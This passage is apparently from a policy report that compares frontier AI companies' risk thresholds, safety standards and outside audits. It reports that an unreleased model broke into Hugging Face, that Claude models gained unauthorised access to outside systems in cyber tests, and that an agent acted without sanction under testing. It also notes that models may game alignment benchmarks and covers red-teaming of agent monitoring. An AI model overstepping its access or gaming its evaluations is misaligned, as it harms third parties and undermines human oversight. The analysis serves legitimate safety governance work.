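| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the safety group's advice | Internal governance bodies | Management; named staff are responsible for reducing each risk |
| What follows | At least the current level of protection, and a published risk analysis | Safeguards before release | Safeguards and a safety case before general release | No release until the rate falls |

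The first three thresholds sound alike but measure the model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline for its lower threshold. For its higher one, which concerns novel weapons, the baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Those models could already supply a good deal of biological knowledge. If a trial showed that a new model helped people far more than a search engine but only slightly more than a 2023 chatbot, that result would count for more under OpenAI's definition than under Anthropic's higher threshold.

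The companies also differ over how much harm must be possible for a model to reach their higher thresholds. Anthropic's concerns weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. OpenAI's, called Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that, connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out every step of making a biological threat without human intervention. A model might be able to do the specialist's design work or run a laboratory, but not both.

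Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed, as well as on the model's knowledge. Estimating this takes further judgement, so two assessors could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

xAI's threshold measures something else altogether. The answer rate shows how well the model refuses, so a very knowledgeable model with dependable refusals would pass. At Anthropic or OpenAI, the same model would cross the capability threshold first, and the company would then have to show that its safeguards were good enough. xAI's approach makes some sense for a product that people can reach only through the company's servers. It is much less reassuring if somebody steals the weights, because a thief can train the refusals away.

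Even companies that use the same risk labels can define them differently. Microsoft and OpenAI both use "High" and "Critical" for biological risk. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps with known threats, and Critical only if it helps with new threats or can automate the whole process. The same model could therefore be Critical at Microsoft and High at OpenAI.

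Once a model crosses a threshold, a framework is only as strong as its test of the safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2 for its clearer structure but criticises the safeguards sections for not specifying a level of assurance. Without a specified level, two companies could both promise "robust" safeguards and mean quite different things.

### The figures that Anthropic dropped

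Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer to a reproducible method than the current one does. It included a rule on using 1% of computing power for elicitation, and a 6× safety buffer between the model under test and the threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with improvements in how efficiently a developer uses it. Developers test at intervals, so without a buffer, a somewhat larger successor to a model that just passes could cross the threshold before the next round of tests.

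In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both figures with requirements to match the effort a likely attacker would make and to estimate informally how further training would change the results. It argued that new research can quickly make a specific method outdated, and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, since a predefined test might miss a new danger or signal danger too early.

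These arguments drew on some experience. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) lists how it fell short during the first year. Staff completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the 6× buffer, so the company relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk.

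This record can support arguments both for and against numerical rules. Nobody knew how to measure the buffer, which is a good reason not to make it a standard. But the company could identify its own failures because the rules were specific. It could tell that it was three days late because there was a deadline, whereas an outsider would struggle to show that a company had failed to match an attacker's "expected efforts".

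Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that flexible requirements allow developers to differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment, and it suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents. The company has since proposed shared limits on capability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each limit before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check. OpenAI did suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model had reached a limit.

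### When has AI sped up AI research?

Thresholds are hard to apply even inside one company, as automated AI research shows. Anthropic considers its threshold for such research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. In its policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9×. Two such years would produce 81× growth, so the rate of progress has doubled if the company achieves roughly 81× in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive isn't enough, because doubling the work doesn't necessarily double the progress.

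The company must also judge why progress has sped up. It has to be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend has to look likely to accelerate further. A developer can measure the size of a training run fairly easily, but it can only estimate how fast its work would have progressed without AI assistance.

OpenAI uses a different threshold. In version 2 of its framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it enables a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. The two companies use different baselines and units, so their numbers are hard to compare directly. But a threefold acceleration could plausibly meet Anthropic's threshold and fall short of Critical at OpenAI.

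Anthropic has repeatedly revised its wording. In April 2026 it clarified that "doubling" referred to progress, not productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on the updated thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. The company gives sensible reasons for these changes, but the changes make findings from different months harder to compare, because a finding of "not crossed" in March was based on a slightly different test from the same finding in August.

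Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusions about this threshold, or with its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its models had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its risk report that month still put the catastrophic risk from automated research at very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

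*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents that appeared to conflict. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, the company said it did not believe the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a financial filing on November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by counting progress that the company either observes or expects. Another developer with the same evidence could still make a different forecast and report that it had not met the threshold.

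Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review of any risk report that covers models past the threshold and has significant redactions. It also plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work and to pursue ambitious security projects. Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically trigger a halt, but the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Other companies' frameworks don't oblige them to do the same.

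### What formal standards add

Standards bodies have published documents that apply to all kinds of AI companies. These documents help companies organise work and keep records, but the main ones do little to resolve the differences between the frameworks.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, much as ISO 9001 does for quality. The organisation first defines which of its activities and products the management system covers. It then writes an AI policy, assesses the risks, considers how its AI systems could affect people and society, and selects controls to address what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as where data came from, how staff test a system, and which events they log. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. It must also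 audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any failures.

A company can follow the standard privately or pay an outside body to certify it. Certificates normally run for three years, with a surveillance visit each year. Amazon Web Services announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. The Amazon certificate covers four named services: a business assistant, a tool that reads scanned documents, a transcription tool, and Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Microsoft has obtained certification for its 365 Copilot assistants. The scope of a certificate matters because one for a service that runs models doesn't necessarily cover the team that trained them, which may work for another company.

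Readers can learn little about how a company trained its models from a valid certificate, even one that covers development. For example, a developer's written procedure might require a biological test of twenty questions, with one attempt at each, before every release. The certifier could confirm from the records that staff followed the procedure and that managers reviewed the results and acted on them. The certifier may also ask whether the developer's risk assessment supports such a short test, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum number of questions or attempts and no maximum safe score. The developer sets its own risk criteria and the certifier checks that it has a working system for meeting them, so a rival with a test fifty times as demanding could hold the same certificate.

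Management-system standards in general have this limit, but they still have some value. A certified company should at least have someone responsible for each risk, records of what staff did, and a way to notice when they didn't follow the rules. All three would have helped the auditor of the biological claim discussed earlier.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance and offers no certification. It has four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibilities and building a culture of managing risk. "Map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could affect. "Measure" means assessing the risks found, and "manage" means dealing with them according to their importance. Each function lists outcomes, such as documented tests and regular monitoring, and the organisation chooses how to achieve them. NIST explicitly declines to prescribe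 how much risk is tolerable.

A companion profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, is more relevant to frontier models. It lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, and suggests actions for each. Two developers could both follow it and still differ on every threshold and test in the table above.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting more demanding documents through a joint committee, JTC 21. The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality and governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and checks that a system conforms to the rules. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. It is closer to product regulation than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because it focuses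 on complying with the EU's AI Act and protecting people's health, safety and rights. The Act requires providers to have written procedures for designing and testing a system, managing its data, and monitoring it after sale.

The Commission asked for these standards mainly for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The standards apply to a frontier developer when it supplies such a system, but they aren't rules for training a general-purpose model. For the most advanced models, the EU relies on the code of practice, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. This common requirement on method is stronger than most of METR's headings, but each signatory still proposes where the tiers lie and how to measure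 them.

### Which stages of training have no shared standard

Pre-training and post-training have no shared engineering standard. Data filtering, capability testing and internal use have partial or general ones.

| Stage | What each developer decides for itself | Nearest shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which dangerous material to remove, and how much may slip through | General ISO/IEC standards on data quality |
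| Pre-training | When to stop and test, and what result would end the run | None specific to the stage |
| Post-training | What to reward, and how to check what the model learned from it | None specific to the stage |
| Capability testing | How hard to push the model, and what margin to keep | STREAM, for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks |
| Internal use | When staff may start using a model, and how closely to monitor it | General standards for access control |
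| Protection of the weights | Which attackers to defend against | ISO/IEC 27001, and security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND |

ISO/IEC 5338, a general standard on the life cycle of AI systems, lists processes that a developer should have, from setting requirements to retiring the system. But knowing that a developer has a verification process doesn't show which behaviours it verified in a model with thousands of uses. Aviation authorities, by contrast, accept software standards that require more checking where a failure would be worse.

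Security is the exception. When Anthropic outlined its planned protections in 2024, it referred to ISO 27001 for managing security risks and to SLSA, a public framework for proving that nobody has tampered with software on its way from author to user. Its current policy describes some future protections in terms of RAND's security levels. Thieves and spies attack AI companies in much the same ways as they attack other companies, so Anthropic's engineers could borrow from existing security standards, but they had nothing comparable for deciding what to reward in post-training.

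The lack of a common method is probably most serious in post-training, because so much of the recent gain in ability comes from it. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the scoring system is badly designed, the model can learn to exploit it. Developers can look for this by reading transcripts, training separate models to detect it, or holding back some tasks as a check. No standard sets how many transcripts to examine, what rate of cheating is acceptable, or when to discard a run.

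An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows the risk of such a choice. During testing, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring it because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for about two weeks and putting its largest training run on hold. It also introduced software that checks every token a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. The company made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI chose the alert time, the acceptable cost and the capability threshold itself, and a competitor could choose differently on all three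 without breaching any of the standards above.

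## Are developers audited to a common standard?

Developers are not audited to a common standard. Leading developers let some outsiders test their models, and in 2026 a few also began showing them internal records. But each engagement has its own terms, and the assessor usually has no agreed criteria for judging the company, so most of this work is closer to expert review than to audit. METR carried out several of the best-documented engagements, and people mistook it for an auditor. It later published a clarification that it had never meant to claim that role or to suggest that its work amounted to meaningful oversight.

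Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because its training taught it to game them.

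### How practice has changed since 2025

*Frontier AI Auditing* surveys outside assessment in detail as of December 2025. Brundage and colleagues relied partly on their own experience, because so little of this work is public. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or other organisations that test models. They know the obstacles well, but some would benefit if demand for auditing grew.

Research has found that evaluators' access seldom went beyond black-box queries. Those given a model before release rarely had it more than a few weeks ahead, and they almost never saw training data. Companies often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on an evaluator's questions, and such training would make the questions useless for later tests.

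A few evaluators now have much more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot on the risk that AI agents used inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR could access internal models and their raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, shortly after the company signed a White House accord in which signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), put the team at six people. They received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

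Time still limits how thorough an assessment can be. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months. Evaluators also lost time to technical problems, some of which appeared only after a test had been running for hours. Providers updated models halfway through an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the testers. An evaluator who doesn't notice such a change will report a score for the wrong model. The longest engagements have since grown to several weeks or months, but the UK AI Security Institute still ran out of time before finishing its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

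Reporting on outside testing has improved in one respect. In 2025, system cards often mentioned outside testers only in general terms, and Google DeepMind didn't name its testers at all. METR now begins its reviews of Anthropic by stating what the company had the right to remove and whether it used that right, so readers can tell when something is missing.

The scope of assessments has also widened. The survey found that outsiders mostly tested models for dangerous abilities and, increasingly, for tendencies such as deception. It found little scrutiny of how companies detect abuse across many accounts, and no explicit outside assessment of a company's safety culture. In 2026, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several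 gaps, including that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. Tests of a finished model would not have revealed this gap, because it was in how OpenAI supervised its models during training.

Most assessments still cover a single point in time. Anthropic's August risk report describes its position on July 15, but METR published its two reviews on October 20 and November 5. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. An early project called stampr-AI checks whether a model available online still gives the responses that identify a particular version. This can alert people that an assessment may be out of date.

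Few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Companies also differed in how willing they were to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, whereas Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent, although Meta did take part in METR's pilot. The survey identified no outside test of a Chinese model before its release.

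### METR's changing terms at Anthropic

Even when the same organisation reviews the same company, the terms can differ from one engagement to the next.

| Engagement | What METR could examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and answers to a checklist | METR could not publish the checklist answers |
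| February–March 2026 pilot at four companies | Internal models and their raw reasoning | The report notes any redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| October 2026 review on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| November 2026 assessment of research speed | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed much of the key evidence |

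The first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take harmful actions on their own initiative. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits to meet the lowest of their proposed assurance levels. METR compared the public draft with the full one to judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Opus 4.6, it again saw the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. Other assessors could easily make the same comparison, which protects readers from a company that removes unfavourable facts by calling them trade secrets.

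A developer may also revise its report in response to a review. When METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, Anthropic planned revisions. METR (2026) then published its original review alongside an updated one and explained the differences in an appendix. Without the original review, readers wouldn't have known that Anthropic's first argument fell short.

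The reviewers in October 2026 had much narrower access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the deeper access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

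METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its reasons were much less reassuring. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked, and this reason will weaken as models improve. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

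Anthropic made no redactions, and after its feedback METR made only minor wording changes and clarifications and improved a methodological point. But a company's right to veto a review matters even if it goes unused, because when companies can block critical reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set, and outsiders can't tell how many are missing. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses under the new arrangement.

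### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to establish how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work ran from August 12 to October 29. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. By contrast, the deepest engagements that Brundage and colleagues knew of had included a single staff interview.

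METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mainly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access exceeded its expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and spoke to researchers who could explain them. It did not ask to try those models and was not given the chance, so it had to rely on Anthropic's measurements.

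Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. This range matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the rate of progress has doubled, and the range includes rates well below and well above that.

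Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that the interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about the choice of models. When METR varied its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

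Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The evaluators also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. One researcher told them that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster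 may still wait just as long for the training run.

The public can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it stated its main conclusions freely. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

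Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a company that fears a race has grounds to keep its competitors from learning methods that speed up research. But it would also want to keep those methods secret for ordinary commercial reasons, so an outsider can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence without making any of it public.

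Private access still gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but they would give readers different impressions of how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

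Other people's reports of an assessment can also omit its uncertainty. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It leaves out both the range and the limitation to well-specified tasks.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can help a developer find problems it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found a fourth incident in August, when they came across transcripts the search had missed while gathering material for METR. The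 company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Evaluators can therefore cause harm as well as detect it, and rules for them should cover the safety of their test environments.

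### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no fee for the November assessment, so it meets the most obvious financial test. But it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have provided access and tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that works on a company's hardware and in its offices also relies on that company to do its job.

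Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

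Two months later, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an important threshold by July, which is some evidence that these ties don't prevent criticism. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR could not compel Anthropic to answer a question or release a document, and it needs the company's cooperation for its next assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence implicitly pressures evaluators to avoid findings that might lose them access. Other fields have the same problem but limit it with compulsory audits, standard contracts and regulatory supervision.

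### Tests by a rival

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both tested the models through the interfaces that customers use, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

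OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Its own o3 and o4-mini models declined less often but made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 generally behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models.

In this exercise, each tester could apply the same tests to both companies' models. Scores from separate system cards are much harder to compare because the companies use different methods. A rival also has the expertise and computing power that many outside evaluators lack. But competitors have an interest in the result, and neither company examined how the other trained its models or managed risk internally. The companies also chose their own tests, so the exercise compared models but did not establish what counts as adequate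 behaviour.

### Government testing before release

The US and UK governments have each set up an institute to test advanced models. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested the biological, cyber and software abilities of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In the Claude tests, the American team also tried to get past the model's built-in safeguards using publicly known techniques, and succeeded in most cases.

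By 2025, some of the work was more collaborative, as OpenAI described that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, a model without trained refusals, and internal policy guidance. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports, which OpenAI used to strengthen its protections. CAISI received early access to an OpenAI agent that could operate a computer, then tested the released version and found two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

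Government institutes have some advantages over private evaluators. Their budgets don't depend on developers, and their staff may have access to classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. The British institute reported annual funding of £66 million, although Brundage and colleagues note that the American one has far fewer resources. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Both institutes have relied on developers for early access, and the public seldom sees a full account of their methods. The British institute publishes a relatively large amount, but even its findings often appear as a short section in a company's system card.

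Government tests can go wrong too. The UK institute published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour while the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans its own assessment of the transcripts. Publishing the report set a useful example because it lets other evaluators learn from the incident.

The governments have also begun to coordinate through an international network, set up in 2024, that included institutes or agencies from nine countries and the European Commission. Members have run joint tests of AI agents. This coordination may eventually produce common methods, but testers in London or Washington can still assess a model without comparing it with a shared pass mark.

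### Rules for assessors

Several organisations have written rules or guidance relevant to outside assessment, but these documents cover different parts of it, and some were written for products or management systems rather than frontier developers.

| Document | Who is behind it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on third-party assessments | Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers | Initial good practice for assessing frontier models |
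| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors | Minimum conditions for outside evaluations |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | International standards bodies | Bodies that certify AI management systems |
| SOC 2 | The American accountants' professional body | A service provider's security and related controls |
| AIUC-1 | AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up | Risks from AI agents that businesses use |

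Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its report on third-party assessments matters because these companies decide what evaluators can see. If they all followed the same practices, evaluators would have less to negotiate for each assessment. But the report gives the view of the companies under assessment, and Brundage and colleagues describe it only as an initial statement of best practices.

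In December 2025, evaluators including METR, RAND, SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first document, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared standard should make it easier for evaluators to refuse poor terms, provided their peers also hold to it. A company that dislikes the conditions can still look for an assessor outside the group, whose eight founders are all based in the United States or the United Kingdom.

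ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is more formal but applies to a different kind of assessor. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general international standard for bodies that certify management systems. An accreditation body can use it to judge whether a certifier has people who understand AI well enough to audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001, which should make certificates from different certifiers more consistent. It doesn't make ISO/IEC 42001 itself more demanding, and it doesn't cover an organisation such as METR when it assesses a model or reviews a risk report.

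Business customers are more likely to come across SOC 2, in which an independent accounting firm examines a service provider's controls. The examination always covers security and sometimes covers availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed at a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Some leading AI developers have these reports. They can help a customer judge whether a company controls staff access to its systems, but SOC 2 does not test whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

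AIUC-1 is meant to fill some of the gap for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and wider social harms. An auditor checks the controls, and testers repeatedly try to make the agent fail. A business that wants an agent to handle refunds, for example, could ask for a SOC 2 report on the supplier and an AIUC-1 certificate for the agent's behaviour. An insurer can then use the results to set its terms. Brundage and colleagues cite this as a way for audits to make AI risks easier to insure, though two of them work for the company behind the standard.

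This pairing works best for companies that build products on someone else's model. An auditor can test whether an agent gives refunds to ineligible customers, and the insurer can estimate the cost of a mistake. Neither document explains how to examine a frontier training run or judge a forecast about automated research. Security auditing in general is well established, but Brundage and colleagues found that outside checks on AI-specific protections, such as those for model weights, were much less developed.

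### What staff may tell an evaluator

Interviews can reveal problems that nobody wrote down, but only if employees know what they may discuss. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows what can happen when a company and its staff disagree about those limits.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

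The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. An employee could break a rule on confidential information while doing authorised work with an evaluator, particularly if the company hadn't made clear which material the work covered. A company could also use a broad confidentiality rule to punish an inconvenient disclosure. An outsider would need to see the policy, the terms of METR's engagement and the messages to tell which happened.

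Whatever happened, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. An engagement agreement could reduce the uncertainty by listing the subjects staff may discuss, naming someone who can approve exceptions quickly, and protecting employees who stay within those limits. The evaluator could then report any question the company stopped its staff from answering.

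## What does the lack of common practice do to assurance?

Developers choose their own tests, records and audit terms, so two identical safety claims can rest on very different evidence. This can mislead readers even when every developer and auditor is honest.

### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose two developers test the same model on the same hacking tasks, and both treat a score of 50% as dangerous, although real developers also disagree about the threshold. The first gives the model one attempt at each task, finds that it succeeds 8% of the time, and reports that it is far below the threshold. The second allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If every attempt at every task has an independent 8% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, so the model solves about 57% of the tasks and is over the threshold.

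Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes three measures. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and passᵏ is the chance that all k succeed. Which one matters depends on the situation. If an attacker can try ten exploits on a website and see which one works, the relevant measure is pass@10. Someone with ten recipes for a pathogen may have no way to tell which is right, so pass@10 could overstate the risk. A business that wants an agent to pay its invoices needs success every time, which is what passᵏ measures.

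The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, two models attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. A Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for an Opus model. But the Opus model solved six tasks on all eight attempts, while the Gemini model solved none that consistently.

Readers can't convert one measure into another just by knowing the number of attempts. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, an average hides differences between tasks. In each of these invented tests, 8% of single attempts succeed:

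| Difficulty of the tasks | Single attempts that succeed | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has an 8% chance of success | 8% | 57% |
| Half have a 16% chance, half are impossible | 8% | 41% |
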